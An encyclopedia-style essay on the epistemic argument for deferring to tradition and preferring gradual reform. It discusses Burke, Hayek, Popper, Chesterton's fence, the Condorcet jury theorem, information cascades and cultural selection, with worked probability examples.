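# The epistemic case for gradual social change and inherited tradition

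## What the argument claims

The epistemic case for gradual change is an argument in political philosophy that traditions deserve some deference and that reform should usually go in small steps. A tradition here is a practice, rule or institution that people follow largely because earlier generations passed it down. The argument is epistemic because it rests on what people do and do not know, rather than on any value that old things have in themselves. It took its modern form in the debate over the French Revolution. It is usually made against wholesale redesign, which replaces many connected rules or institutions at once according to a plan.

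In its simplest form it has three premises:

1. One person, or one generation, has too little reasoning power and experience to foresee how a society will respond to a large change.
2. Inherited practices carry information about what works, some of which nobody now alive could put into words.
3. People can see and undo the mistakes in a small change more easily than the mistakes in a large one.

The argument concludes that long-standing practice should get the benefit of the doubt, and that those who want change should prefer piecemeal reform. They should alter one limited part and compare the result with what they expected before going on. Strong enough evidence can outweigh the presumption in favor of existing practice, so the argument does not forbid reform.

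Human ignorance alone does not justify this conclusion. The philosopher C. D. Broad made this point in 1913, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism* quotes. Broad granted that because society is so complex, reformers will probably miss some effects of any scheme. But a conservative also needs grounds for thinking that the unforeseen effects are more likely to be bad than good, and Broad saw none. Keeping an old rule while circumstances change also has unforeseen effects.

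The other premises fill this gap in different ways. If inherited practices carry information about what works, then departing from them blindly is more likely to do harm than good. If small mistakes are easy to reverse, then small steps make sense even for someone who can't tell whether the surprises will be good or bad. These two recommendations are separate and can conflict. Suppose a government abolished its ancient village courts twenty years ago, and people have since arranged their affairs around the replacement. Respect for tradition is a reason to bring the courts back, but the preference for small steps is a reason not to bring them all back at once.

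### Burke, Hayek and Popper

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), the Irish-born British MP Edmund Burke (1729–1797) argued against the French revolutionaries of 1789, who meant to rebuild government on universal rights. He treated government as an experimental science, which nobody can learn from principles alone. Because it takes more experience than anyone gains in a lifetime, he argued, people should use "infinite caution" before pulling down an institution, provided it has served society tolerably well for ages. He still allowed for improvement, comparing France's old constitution to a castle with its foundations and some of its walls still standing, which the French could have repaired.

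Much of the *Reflections* is not epistemic. Burke also defended hereditary property, rank and the established religion, and a reader can accept his caution without accepting these. His most famous success lends only indirect support to a claim about the limits of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with predicting the revolutionary Terror three years ahead, but he based the prediction on the view that naked force takes over once people stop obeying out of customary loyalty. That view may well be right, but it is about obedience.

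Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), an economist from Vienna, argued from the 1940s to the 1980s against the belief that people can design a society, starting with the case for central economic planning. He admired Burke and, like him, identified with the Old Whigs, the early English party of limited government, but he did not call himself a conservative. In *Why I am Not a Conservative*, the postscript to his 1960 book *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek granted that the case for slow change in institutions and public policy is strong. He objected that conservatives can slow a society down but cannot give it a direction, and that they admire unplanned growth only when it happened in the past. Where government control had stifled such growth, he wanted "a great deal of change of policy", and he denied that bad policies become better as they get older.

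Hayek judges an institution largely by whether it grew without a designer and leaves people free to try something else. An old state monopoly fails this test despite its long history. But his position has a difficulty, because sweeping away old controls is itself a large change whose effects nobody can foresee. *Why I am Not a Conservative* responds that market forces will bring about the necessary adjustments, even though no one can say how. A reader who accepts the first premise may wonder why this confidence is better justified than the planner's.

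Karl Popper (1902–1994), a philosopher of science also from Vienna, wrote his main political works in New Zealand around the Second World War. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he criticized both the belief that laws of history fix where society is heading and "utopian engineering", the attempt to remodel a whole society from a blueprint. But he did want the state to fight poverty, unemployment and disease, and to protect the economically weak from the economically strong. Hayek's followers generally expect that kind of social engineering to backfire and increase the state's power.

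Popper's fullest treatment of tradition is a 1948 lecture, "Towards a Rational Theory of Tradition", reprinted in *Conjectures and Refutations* (Popper, 1962), which he dedicated to Hayek. He told his audience of rationalists that their side had mostly ignored Burke and had never properly answered him. Yet he also placed Burke among the "anti-rationalists", who accept tradition as simply given. Popper proposed a critical attitude instead. Nobody can step outside all traditions, he argued, but people can become aware of a particular one, work out what it does, and then keep, change or drop it.

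On this account, traditions do for social life roughly what theories do for the study of nature. They bring order, so that people can predict how others will behave and act sensibly on the prediction. They also give people something to criticise. Popper suggested that science began when Greek philosophers started passing on their myths and inviting others to come up with better ones. A reformer who discards all existing traditions to start afresh loses both benefits. The new society will still need small adjustments, and its faults will take time to discover, whereas people already know many of the faults of the society they have. The reformer's own ideals also came from the old traditions and mean little without them.

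Popper claimed less for tradition than Burke did. He thought that the mere existence of regularities may matter more than their particular merits. The rule about which side of the road to drive on, for example, is valuable because everyone follows it, not because the choice of left or right contains hidden wisdom. Such a tradition gives people a reason to avoid sudden or confusing change, but no reason to think it is better than an alternative everyone could learn. Broad's objection also applies to Popper's remark that a society built from blueprints has no reason to be better than ours, because Popper has not shown that it would be worse.

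Popper's better argument was that certain traditions are difficult to restore once lost. His example was scientific research. The head of the university in New Zealand had denounced its neglect of research in an excellent speech, but Popper doubted that the speech would establish a research tradition there. If some traditions are easy to destroy and very hard to rebuild, caution is reasonable even when good and bad surprises are equally likely.

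Popper may not have been fair to Burke. A blog commentary, Critical Rationalism's *Notes on Karl Popper's "Towards a Rational Theory of Tradition"*, finds many similarities between the two, and Burke's talk of experimental science does sound like Popper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Burke as an opponent of arrogant individual reason, not of reason as such. But in a passage that Critical Rationalism quotes, Burke warned that the effects of political measures are often slow to appear, so a measure that does harm at first may prove excellent later, and the reverse. Popper's reformer has to learn from results, and if those take a generation to arrive, a small trial can mislead its designers just as a large one can.

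Hayek and Popper were closer on how far criticism may go. In another passage quoted by Critical Rationalism, Hayek allowed the social scientist to question any of a society's values, but never all of them at once. Popper likewise held that people criticise some traditions using other traditions.

Burke, Hayek and Popper would judge an old tariff on imported grain differently. If the tariff had served the country tolerably well for a long time, Burke would put the burden of proof on those who want it gone. Hayek would see it as a government barrier to trade and give its age no weight. Popper would ask whom it hurts, and would probably try a limited change and watch the results.

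### Chesterton's fence

Most people now encounter the argument as "Chesterton's fence". The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down* traces it to *The Thing* (1929), by the English writer G. K. Chesterton. In his example, a reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A more intelligent reformer refuses and sends him off to think. If he can come back and say what the fence is for, the second reformer may let him destroy it.

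The rule is modest. Both characters are reformers, and the fence may still come down, but the person who wants it removed must first carry out an inquiry. The rule covers only removal, so it does not restrict someone who wants to put up new fences.

Chesterton's own words concern the fence's *use*, but later versions shift the demand slightly, to the reasons behind it. John F. Kennedy, in a 1945 notebook that The Society of G.K. Chesterton cites, credited Chesterton with the advice to learn why someone put the fence up before taking it down. Zarncke and Bloom's *Chesterton's fence* similarly asks for the reasoning behind the existing state of affairs. A farmer may have built the fence to hold cattle that are long gone, while it now keeps children away from a quarry. A reformer who knew only the farmer's reason would pass Kennedy's test and still make a serious mistake by removing the fence.

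Chesterton also left open what to do when a search for the fence's use finds nothing. A failed search is stronger evidence that the fence has no use if the search would probably have found one that existed. If *p* is the prior probability that the fence has a hidden use, and *d* is the probability that the search would find that use if it exists, then the probability of a hidden use after a failed search is *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*). If *p* is 50%, a failed search lowers the probability to about 9% when *d* is 90%, but only to about 44% when *d* is 20%.

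For a real fence, *d* may be high, because somebody built it on purpose and the neighbours may remember why. It may be low for customs because, as Popper observed, people rarely set out to create a tradition, so there may be no original reason to find. The rule would then protect a useless custom for ever if applied strictly, and would let a reformer remove a valuable one after a token search if applied loosely. It also doesn't account for who is harmed during the search, which matters a good deal if the custom keeps someone out of school or off the electoral roll.

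### Two views that resemble it

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) offered a reason to preserve things that does not depend on ignorance. He defended a bias towards keeping what has value, even when something more valuable could replace it. A review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that the bias is not absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a numerical example to contrast his view with utilitarianism. A utilitarian is indifferent between adding something worth five units without losing anything and adding something worth ten by destroying something worth five. Cohen's conservative prefers the first option because the second destroys something valuable.

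If planners knew every consequence of every reform, the epistemic case would no longer apply, because its premises are about ignorance and error. Cohen's bias would still apply, since he thought a conservative could believe that the greatest building ever would replace an old one, and that it was right to build it, and still be distraught at the loss of the old one.

Philosophers contest Cohen's view on grounds that have little to do with social reform. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, reports Samuel Scheffler's objection that a painter can care about particular paintings, and not just the total amount of beauty in the world, without especially wanting to preserve old ones. O'Brien, in *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021), argues that Cohen's own examples fail to favour his thesis over standard theories of value, and offers a new example that does. Quigley instead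 bases the conservative bias on people's attachments and the value of being content with what one has. Someone could reject all these accounts and still think that wholesale redesign is reckless.

Fairness is another non-epistemic reason to go slowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Henry Sidgwick's worry that correcting an unjust rule can be unjust to people who made plans in good faith under it. This worry would remain even if everyone knew exactly what the correction would do.

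The argument is also easily confused with "epistemic conservatism", a view in the theory of knowledge with almost the same name. This view holds that already having a belief is some reason to keep it, at least until contrary evidence turns up. It explains why a woman may reasonably go on believing that Canberra is the capital of Australia long after forgetting where she learned it. The view applies to beliefs on any subject and makes no claim about how traditions form. It can even favour reformers, because someone who has long believed that an inherited law does harm has some reason to go on believing it.

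### The mechanisms behind the premises

If inherited practices carry information, some process must have put it there. Many people's judgements may have been pooled over time into what Burke called the "general bank and capital of nations and of ages". Another possible process is cultural selection, which Hayek stressed, where some practices spread or last while others die out, whether or not anyone understands why. Traditions and markets may also draw on dispersed knowledge, the facts about local and passing circumstances that no single person holds, and on tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully put into words. Popper's case for piecemeal reform instead relies on small steps to keep mistakes small and traceable.

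Each of these claims can fail while another holds. If most people who followed a custom merely copied their neighbours, the custom reflects very little independent judgement, but it may still have outlasted worse customs. If circumstances have changed since then, its survival is weak evidence of its worth today, but a reformer can still learn from a small trial. A planner who could gather every local fact would overcome the problem of dispersed knowledge, but mistakes would be no easier to reverse. If a reform takes decades to show its effects, or works only in combination with several others, reformers may learn almost nothing from a small trial, even if the old arrangement contains much wisdom.

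## Tradition as the pooled judgement of many people

In his most quoted epistemic argument, Burke said he suspected that each person's "private stock of reason" is small, and that people would do better to draw on the "general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". He was defending what he called prejudices, settled opinions that people hold without having worked out the grounds for them. He wanted clever people to look for the "latent wisdom" in such opinions before attacking them.

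Burke did not explain in detail how traditions come to contain wisdom. American legal scholars offered an explanation two centuries later because they wanted to know whether judges should follow precedent and custom where the Constitution is vague. In a 1996 article quoted in *Common-Law Constitutionalism and the Limits of Reason* (Vermeule 2007), David Strauss urged great care before rejecting judgements that people had made reflectively and in good faith, especially if later generations had reaffirmed or at least accepted them. In *Burkean Minimalism*, Sunstein (2006) described judges who rule narrowly, respect established practice and distrust their own moral theorizing. He thought the case for this approach was strongest where traditions are at least acceptable, judges are poor at building theories, and a return to the Constitution's original meaning would be intolerable.

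Strauss and Sunstein both relied on a many-minds argument, the claim that a tradition is reliable because many people's judgements went into it. Burke may not have made such an argument. Ferejohn (2010), in *The Lure of Large Numbers*, a review of later books by Sunstein and Vermeule, doubted that Burke's position is an obvious case of one. The legal scholars' version has an advantage over Burke's metaphor because it can use a theorem with explicit conditions.

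### The Condorcet Jury Theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who supported the revolution that Burke attacked, published the theorem in 1785. It assumes that a group votes by majority between two options, one of which is correct, and that each member has the same probability *p*, greater than one half, of choosing correctly. It also assumes that the members' judgements are independent, so learning that one member was right does not change the probability that another was. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

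Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time. With three judges, the probability that all are right is 0.6³, or 21.6%, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With nine judges it is right about 73% of the time, and with 101 judges about 98% of the time, which is more often than most experts would be right.

The majority's accuracy depends heavily on how accurate each judge is. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that further. If each is right 51% of the time, a majority of 101 is still right only about 58% of the time.

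People who follow a tradition lived at different times and never held a vote, but Vermeule grants that this does not matter in itself. The statistical effect requires many separate judgements on one question, whether or not anyone counted them. The question must also have a right answer, so someone who thinks that moral and political questions have none can't use the theorem to defend a moral tradition.

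Independence is a harder condition to meet, even where nobody copies anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that people who share evidence, concepts or methods tend to be right together and wrong together. Suppose that the shared evidence is good in 80% of cases, where each person is right 70% of the time, and misleading in the other 20%, where each is right only 20% of the time. Each person's overall accuracy is still 60%. But a majority of 101 is now right only about 80% of the time, and a million more people would not improve on that, since nearly the whole crowd goes wrong whenever the evidence misleads. (Copies of a single AI model, which share their errors, would be an extreme case.)

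Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe the independence condition as "notoriously violated" and prove a revised theorem in which large groups are fallible but still more reliable than small ones. This is probably enough for Burke, who claimed only that the common bank holds more wisdom than any one person does. Shared evidence limits how reliable a tradition can be, but the tradition could still be more reliable than its critics.

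### What happens when people copy

Copying damages pooled judgement more than shared evidence does. The standard model of copying is in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). People decide one after another whether to adopt a practice that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a piece of private evidence, which in this example points the right way 60% of the time. Each can see what earlier people chose, but not what evidence they had. Everyone is trying only to choose correctly, not to fit in. Suppose the practice is in fact good.

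Ann goes first. She has only her own evidence, so she adopts the practice if it is favourable and rejects it if not.

Bob can work out Ann's evidence from her choice. If his own evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel exactly and he tosses a coin.

Carol chooses third. If Ann and Bob chose differently, their evidence cancels and Carol is in the position Ann was in. If both adopted the practice, Carol knows that Ann's evidence was favourable and that Bob's probably was, although he may have tossed a coin. Before looking at her own evidence, she should put the probability that the practice is good at about 63%. Unfavourable evidence would lower this to about 53%, which is still above half, so she adopts the practice whatever her evidence is.

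Dan knows this about Carol, so he learns nothing from her choice. He has the same information she had, makes the same calculation and adopts the practice too, as does everyone after him. This is an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so later choices add no information. If Ann and Bob had both rejected the practice, everyone after them would have rejected it by the same reasoning.

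The probability of a wrong cascade follows from the first two choices. Ann and Bob both adopt with probability 0.6 × 0.6 plus half of 0.6 × 0.4, which is 48%. They both reject with probability 0.4 × 0.4 plus half of 0.4 × 0.6, which is 28%. In the remaining 24% of cases they differ, and the process starts again with Carol and Dan. Correct cascades therefore outnumber wrong ones 48 to 28, so the line ends in a wrong cascade about 37% of the time.

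A line of 101 people who reason this way ends up right about 63% of the time, compared with 60% for one person alone and 98% for a vote on everyone's separate evidence. The line does worse than the vote because people's choices stop revealing their evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later review of this research, shows that copying in this simple model captures less than half of the possible gain from pooling evidence, however accurate each person is.

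The number of people who follow a custom may therefore be a very poor measure of how much judgement went into it, since a million people could be acting on the evidence of two. A respected founder makes this worse. If Ann's evidence is even slightly better than everyone else's, and the others know it, Bob defers to her at once and the entire line rests on hers. According to the 2021 review, the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, guarded against this by having its judges vote in reverse order of seniority.

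A serious reply is that cascades break easily. Carol was only 53% confident when her evidence disagreed with her choice, and nobody after her has reason to be more confident. In the model, even a public announcement less informative than one person's private evidence can make people start using their own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a possible case from a village in New Mexico, where a new hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share of 84 growers who planted it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949, after the villagers decided it tasted worse. If cascades collapse this readily, they may explain fads but not customs that last for centuries.

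The reply is only partly right, because other forces can sustain a custom. Sunstein (2007), in *Due Process Traditionalism*, notes that people may keep following a practice they privately think mistaken because they fear for their reputations. Vermeule argues that courts can also sustain a cascade for a long time. If the lower courts have all copied one another into agreement, the US Supreme Court will rarely take a case on the point, and litigants who foresee this will rarely bring one. Such pressures explain how a custom that began as a cascade could last, but they don't improve the evidence for it.

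The model also exaggerates by giving people only two choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their 2021 review that when people can adjust an action by degrees, each choice usually still reveals a little about the evidence behind it, so learning can continue. A tradition about how much seed to sow, which every farmer adjusts slightly, may therefore accumulate more knowledge than a rule that people either obey or break.

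### The Burkean paradox

Vermeule used cascades to argue that Burke's case for deferring to tradition undermines itself. If everyone defers, nobody adds new judgement to the tradition, and the reason for deferring disappears. He called this the Burkean paradox. People who follow a tradition because it is a "bank and capital" of past judgement draw on it without adding to it, as only people who think for themselves can. Following may well be the best choice for each person, as it was for Carol, but it leaves later people with less to draw on.

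In 2016, the Supreme Court struck down Texas abortion regulations by five votes to three, with Chief Justice John Roberts in dissent. When similar regulations from Louisiana came before the Court in *June Medical Services v. Russo* (2020), Roberts cast the deciding vote to strike them down, saying that the earlier decision bound him. He described following precedent as a matter of "basic humility" and quoted Burke's remark about the private stock of reason.

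Vermeule replied in an essay for the legal blog Ius & Iustitium that if the first decision on a question binds all later justices, only the justices in the first majority contribute to the pooled judgement. A margin of one or two votes could then settle the law for good, based on the limited information available at the time. He thought it arrogant to give so few people so much authority, and said that later justices would contribute more by treating the question as new. He did not reject precedent altogether, since it may have other justifications.

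Vermeule's criticism is sound about the pooling of judgement, but Roberts's vote differs from Carol's in one way. Dan could see what Carol chose but not why, whereas judges publish their reasons. Anyone who reads Roberts's opinion can see that he was following precedent and leave his vote out of the count. Most customs have no record of why people followed them.

Courts can also wait before they defer. Vermeule mentions an older, loosely defined common-law idea that only a string of two or more decisions makes a precedent. He had also heard, but could not confirm, that Mexico's Supreme Court had to decide a point five times without contradiction to make one. The cascade model suggests that waiting could help a great deal. If everyone uses their own evidence until one option leads by *k* choices, and people copy only after that, the final consensus is right with probability *p*ᵏ/(*p*ᵏ + (1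 − *p*)ᵏ), where *p* is the accuracy of each person's evidence. With 60% accuracy, this is about 88% for a lead of five and 98% for a lead of ten.

This improvement leaves the people who choose early worse off. Someone who sees a lead of four, but whose own evidence points the other way, would be right about 77% of the time by copying. The rule requires them to choose the other option, which is right only 23% of the time, to help those who choose later. Few people would do this knowingly, although the 2021 review observes that overconfident people do something like it by accident.

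*Courts of Many Minds* (Spiekermann and Goodin 2011) applies the jury theorem to courts that influence one another. It considers judges who give precedent some weight without deferring to it completely, and lines of precedent in which some judges decided independently while others followed. These cases are more realistic than complete independence or pure copying. In them, a line of precedent keeps some value, and how much depends on how many of the judges decided independently.

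A larger majority is not necessarily more reliable. In a large electorate where each person is independently right 51% of the time, the majority is very likely to be right, but the vote will be close. If voters instead follow one opinion leader who happens to be wrong, the wrong side wins by a landslide. A custom that nearly everyone accepts could have come from independent judgements or from copying, and near-unanimity is, if anything, a reason to ask whether people copied one another.

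### What the many minds agreed on

In 2006, Sunstein set out to reconstruct Burke's approach as sympathetically as he could. He was more critical of tradition a year later, when he asked whether the Supreme Court should use long-standing tradition to decide which unwritten rights the Constitution's due process clause protects. He found three problems with the many-minds argument for doing so, including lack of independence.

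It is often unclear what belief people expressed by following a tradition. A society may have executed murderers for centuries because people thought that executions deter crime, or that murderers deserve to die. In the second case, the tradition is no evidence about deterrence. Circumstances also change. Sunstein imagines that the United States, which has always let married couples have as many children as they like, imposes a limit of four in 2050. Under the conditions of their own time, earlier generations judged that couples should be free to choose. If the limit responds to severe overpopulation or a new disease, those generations never considered the question that voters face in 2050.

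Vermeule finds the same difficulty in precedent. The first court to hear a question asks which rule is best, but the next court must also ask how much weight to give the first court's answer, so one can't simply add up their decisions as votes on a single question. He concedes that earlier answers still carry some information. This concession seems important because, even if overpopulation is new, past experience of how families respond to official interference might still help someone designing the limit.

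The remaining problem Sunstein raises is systematic bias. If prejudice makes most people more likely to be wrong than right, the conclusion of Condorcet's theorem reverses, and agreement among a larger crowd is stronger evidence of error. Sunstein suggests that such a bias may have shaped the traditional rejection of interracial marriage. Condorcet himself blamed worse-than-chance judgements on "prejudice", a word Burke used with approval.

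People can be biased without ill will. Vermeule suggests that judges may all overestimate the value of legal procedure because they share a professional training. Their individual skill does not correct this, since they tend to make the same errors. He cites an example by the political scientist Krishna Ladha, in which a group of three experts, each right 80% of the time, becomes certain to reach the right answer when two people who are right only 30% of the time join it. The newcomers help because they tend to be right when the experts are wrong. A tradition formed by people of one class or profession lacks this correction, which is a separate problem from any injustice in excluding others.

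Coercion also removes independence. Living under slavery does not count as approving of it, and a practice that a ruler imposed on millions of people may reflect only the ruler's judgement. Sunstein thinks the aggregative argument has much less force in societies that have long lived under autocratic rule.

### Legislatures and founders have many minds too

Vermeule raises a further objection that would apply even to a tradition that met every condition. Burke compared the common bank with one person's reason, but a judge who declines to follow precedent in a constitutional case does not have to rely on her own reason. She could defer to the legislature that passed the law, or to the people who wrote and ratified the Constitution, and both groups also combined the judgement of many people.

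Precedent does poorly in this comparison if only numbers count. Vermeule counted just 110 justices in the whole history of the Supreme Court, and only a fraction of them took part in any one line of cases. If 21 past justices and nine present ones are each independently right 60% of the time, the past majority is right about 83% of the time and the present majority about 73%. But if today's justices are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time, which more than makes up for their smaller number. Vermeule thinks accuracy probably does rise over time, because people today have seen how earlier decisions turned out. He credits the point to Blaise Pascal and Jeremy Bentham.

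Vermeule contrasts the justices with a founding generation of perhaps a thousand framers and ratifiers, and suggests that in a group that large, almost any individual accuracy above 50% all but guarantees a correct majority answer. This is too strong, because at 51% accuracy a majority of 1,001 independent people is right only about 74% of the time, although at 55% it is right more than 99.9% of the time. He thinks that Burke's argument, combined with Condorcet's jury theorem, implies that judges should defer to current legislatures in all but the clearest cases, rather than follow the founders, whose information is old.

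Ferejohn accepts some of this but thinks Vermeule and Sunstein focus too much on numbers. An institution also has to gather information and pass it to the people who decide, and hierarchy can get in the way. He suggests that judges' norms of deliberation may sometimes work better than the practices of the other branches. Party discipline raises a similar doubt, because if 500 legislators follow two party leaders, the legislature contains closer to two judgements than 500 by Vermeule's own accounting.

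So the comparison between precedent and legislation could go either way, and probably varies from one question to another. Outside the courts, the objection narrows the many-minds argument, which still counts against a lone designer who trusts his own reason over everyone else's experience, but counts much less against a reform, even a sweeping one, that thousands of people have studied, debated and voted on.

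### Replies, and the history a tradition needs

Defenders of tradition can answer that they never asked for complete deference. In a passage that Vermeule quotes, Strauss says tradition deserves only "the benefit of the doubt", and that people may erode or discard a practice if they are quite confident it is wrong. This answer weakens the Burkean paradox, because people who would abandon a custom if they noticed a serious fault convey some information by continuing to follow it, even when they give it little thought.

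Suppose a custom does glaring harm, and each of fifty people in turn has an independent 10% chance of noticing the harm and dropping the custom. The custom has only about a 0.5% chance of surviving all fifty, so its survival would be good evidence that it does no glaring harm. Its survival would not be evidence that it is the best custom available or that it does no subtle harm, since none of the fifty was looking for either. The inference also fails if people who notice a fault are afraid to say so.

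The other reply is that people have reconsidered many traditions repeatedly. When a court applies an old rule to a new dispute, the losing side has a strong motive to find fault with the rule, and the judges see facts that their predecessors did not. A decision to keep the rule may then be a fresh judgement. Strauss's argument is strongest for practices of this sort and weaker for those that later generations "at least accepted", because acceptance can mean only that nobody raised the question. Sunstein allows that most people do not follow traditions mechanically and would drop an evidently silly or harmful one, but he still gives a tradition less weight for every follower who made no judgement of their own.

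Sunstein thinks the most promising defence of following tradition gives up the claim that traditions are especially wise. On this view, even if traditions are only fairly good, judges may do better by following them than by working out the meaning of liberty for themselves. He doubts this, and in any case the argument relies on the weakness of judges and doesn't require that anyone pooled their judgement.

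For pooling to work, many people must have faced roughly the same question, under conditions similar enough to today's, and been right more often than wrong. Some of them must have judged from their own experience before they knew what the others had chosen, and they must have been free to choose differently. Historians can sometimes check this. For example, courts in several countries may have adopted the same rule before any of them cited the others, or families may have given up a custom, missed it and taken it up again. Ten such episodes could provide more evidence for a practice than ten million people who followed it without ever having reason to question it.

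## Tradition as what survived trial and selection

A custom could be worth following even if none of its followers ever exercised independent judgement. Suppose five villages store their grain in five different ways, for no particular reason, and damp ruins the grain in four of them. After a few bad winters only one method remains, because the other villagers have copied it or moved away. None of them needs to know why it works. Hayek stressed this process, which is called cultural selection. Copying makes pooled judgement much less reliable, but in cultural selection it spreads the good method.

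### Hayek's account of how rules evolve

Hayek set out the idea in chapter four of *The Constitution of Liberty* (Hayek, 2011), first published in 1960, and returned to it near the end of his life in *The Fatal Conceit* (Hayek, 1988). The process has four steps:

1. Practices vary. Now and then people break an old rule or stumble on a new one, and they need not intend an improvement. Hayek compared these accidents to genetic mutations.
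2. People copy some of the new practices from those who seem to be doing well, often without knowing which part of the practice matters.
3. Groups with more useful rules grow in numbers and wealth. They displace other groups, or other groups imitate them.
4. Children learn the surviving rules much as they learn a language, so the rules last although nobody can say what they do.

His main example was private property. In his telling, some communities around the ancient Mediterranean let individuals own and trade goods, so each trader could act on what he alone knew. This gave them an advantage over communities where a chief directed everyone's work from his own knowledge. Those who took up private ownership did not do so because they foresaw a commercial civilisation.

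Hayek distinguished this selection of traditions from Social Darwinism, which he thought wrong in many respects. Habits and institutions spread by learning, and people can learn them from anyone, so culture can change far faster than genes. He claimed that the trials of many generations can contain more experience than any one person has, not that earlier generations were wiser than later ones.

This account requires a variety of rules, a condition that Hayek's admirers sometimes leave out. Hayek wanted people to be able to break moral rules if they were willing to face others' disapproval, and he wanted groups with partly different rules to live side by side. Without that variety, there is nothing to select from. If a government forces one set of ideals on everyone, people may not discover any harm until the whole nation declines. A custom that a state has enforced uniformly for three hundred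 years therefore seems to have passed very few tests.

Hayek also denied that survival proves moral worth. He observed that cockroaches have survived too, and he claimed no moral value for them. A nation might even destroy itself by following the teaching of its most saintly people. He concluded only that cultural evolution shifts the burden of proof onto reformers. He still wanted economic analysis to show how a given rule helps people, partly because rulers have so often interfered with the selection.

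Hayek measured a rule's success by its effect on a group's population and wealth. Making women marry at fourteen may increase a group's population, and making everyone work to exhaustion may increase its wealth. Readers who also care about other things will therefore learn less from a rule's success than his account suggests.

### Whether groups compete in the right way

In a 1986 article, the economist Viktor Vanberg objected that Hayek had conflated the argument that people copy practices they see working for other individuals with the argument that rules survive because they benefit the group. The second doesn't follow from the first, because some rules benefit a group but put each person who obeys them at a disadvantage. For example, everyone in a town known for dealing honestly with strangers gains from its reputation, but a cheat in that town gains more.

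An invented model shows the difficulty and how competition between groups might overcome it. Two towns have 100 traders each. In every generation, a cheat leaves 1 + *h* successors (children or imitators), where *h* is the share of honest traders in the town. An honest trader in the same town leaves 0.1 fewer.

| | Honest traders before | Honest traders after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
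| Town A | 80 of 100 | 136 of 172 | 80% | 79% |
| Town B | 20 of 100 | 22 of 118 | 20% | 19% |
| Both towns | 100 of 200 | 158 of 290 | 50% | 54% |

Honesty becomes less common within each town but more common overall, because the more honest town grows faster. This gain can't last unless something keeps the towns different from each other or stops cheats from profiting. Otherwise, once nearly everyone lives in Town A, its slow drift towards cheating becomes the trend for the whole population.

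Later researchers have proposed candidates for both. Perote-Peña (2025), in *F. A. Hayek's Thinking in the Light of Evolutionary Science*, reviews their work and considers Hayek largely vindicated. If newcomers and children copy the majority, a town stays as honest or dishonest as it was. If people are willing to sacrifice something to punish cheats, as volunteers in laboratory games often are, cheats no longer gain from cheating. Punishment is itself a sacrifice for the group, so it raises the same puzzle, but each punisher sacrifices little once many people share the task.

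This is a fair answer to Vanberg, but it has a drawback. Perote-Peña also reports a finding by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two leading theorists of cultural evolution, that enough punishers can keep any arbitrary norm in place. The same habits that protect honesty against cheats could therefore protect a rule that harms everybody. Competition between groups would then have to remove the rule, which may be very slow. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used records from New Guinea to estimate how often groups there had died out, and concluded that this kind of selection would need roughly 500 to 1,000 years to spread a single useful practice. Copying prosperous neighbours is faster, but people have to notice who is prosperous and copy the right thing.

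Vanberg's objection does not apply to conventions that nobody gains by breaking, such as driving on the agreed side of the road or using common words in their usual sense. These conventions need neither punishment nor competition between groups to sustain them. The objection applies mainly to rules that require restraint, which include many of the moral rules Hayek most wanted to defend.

Another early critic, Steele (1987), complained that Hayek never explained in detail how one group displaces another. Perote-Peña replies that Hayek allowed for imitation, war, extinction and differences in birth rates, and that current models do too. This reply defends the theory but makes it harder to use in defence of any particular tradition. If a custom spread by conquest, that may show only that its followers fought well, and if it spread because they had more children, that may show nothing about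 whether the children were glad of it. Perote-Peña rejects one attempt to resolve this problem, which defines a group as whichever people benefit from a trait, because no experiment could then count against group selection.

Vermeule asked for a mechanism of this sort from lawyers who trust precedents because they have survived. One possible mechanism is that people who bear the cost of a bad rule have a reason to keep challenging it in court, so judges get more chances to overturn bad rules than good ones. This may work reasonably well for disputes between businesses, but it works poorly for a constitutional ruling that costs each of fifty million people a few dollars, since none of them has much reason to sue. Legislatures also keep some statutes and repeal others, so surviving a process of selection doesn't distinguish precedent from legislation.

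### Long endurance as evidence

The political theorist Xavier Marquez draws a weaker conclusion from an institution's survival than Hayek did. In a blog post, *Epistemic Arguments for Conservatism IV.5* (2010), he argues that an institution that has lasted through many different circumstances without disaster will probably avoid disaster in many future ones. His argument doesn't require that the institution be the best available, or even that it caused the tolerable results that went with it.

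Marquez traces the argument to Plato's *Statesman*, in which a visitor from Elea defends strict obedience to existing law. A true expert in government would adapt policy to changing circumstances. But if no such expert exists, or nobody can tell the expert from a plausible fraud, a city does better to keep the laws it has survived under so far. Marquez calls this the "not dead yet" criterion.

He later developed the argument in a journal article. *An Epistemic Argument for Conservativism* (Kazuma, 2017), a post on an online philosophy forum, quotes the argument's five steps. Basic institutions last partly because people accept them. People accept them partly because the institutions avoid results that people find intolerable. What people find intolerable has some connection with what really is intolerable. So an institution's endurance is evidence that it has avoided intolerable results in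 varied past circumstances. That record is also evidence about how it will do in circumstances that nobody can yet foresee.

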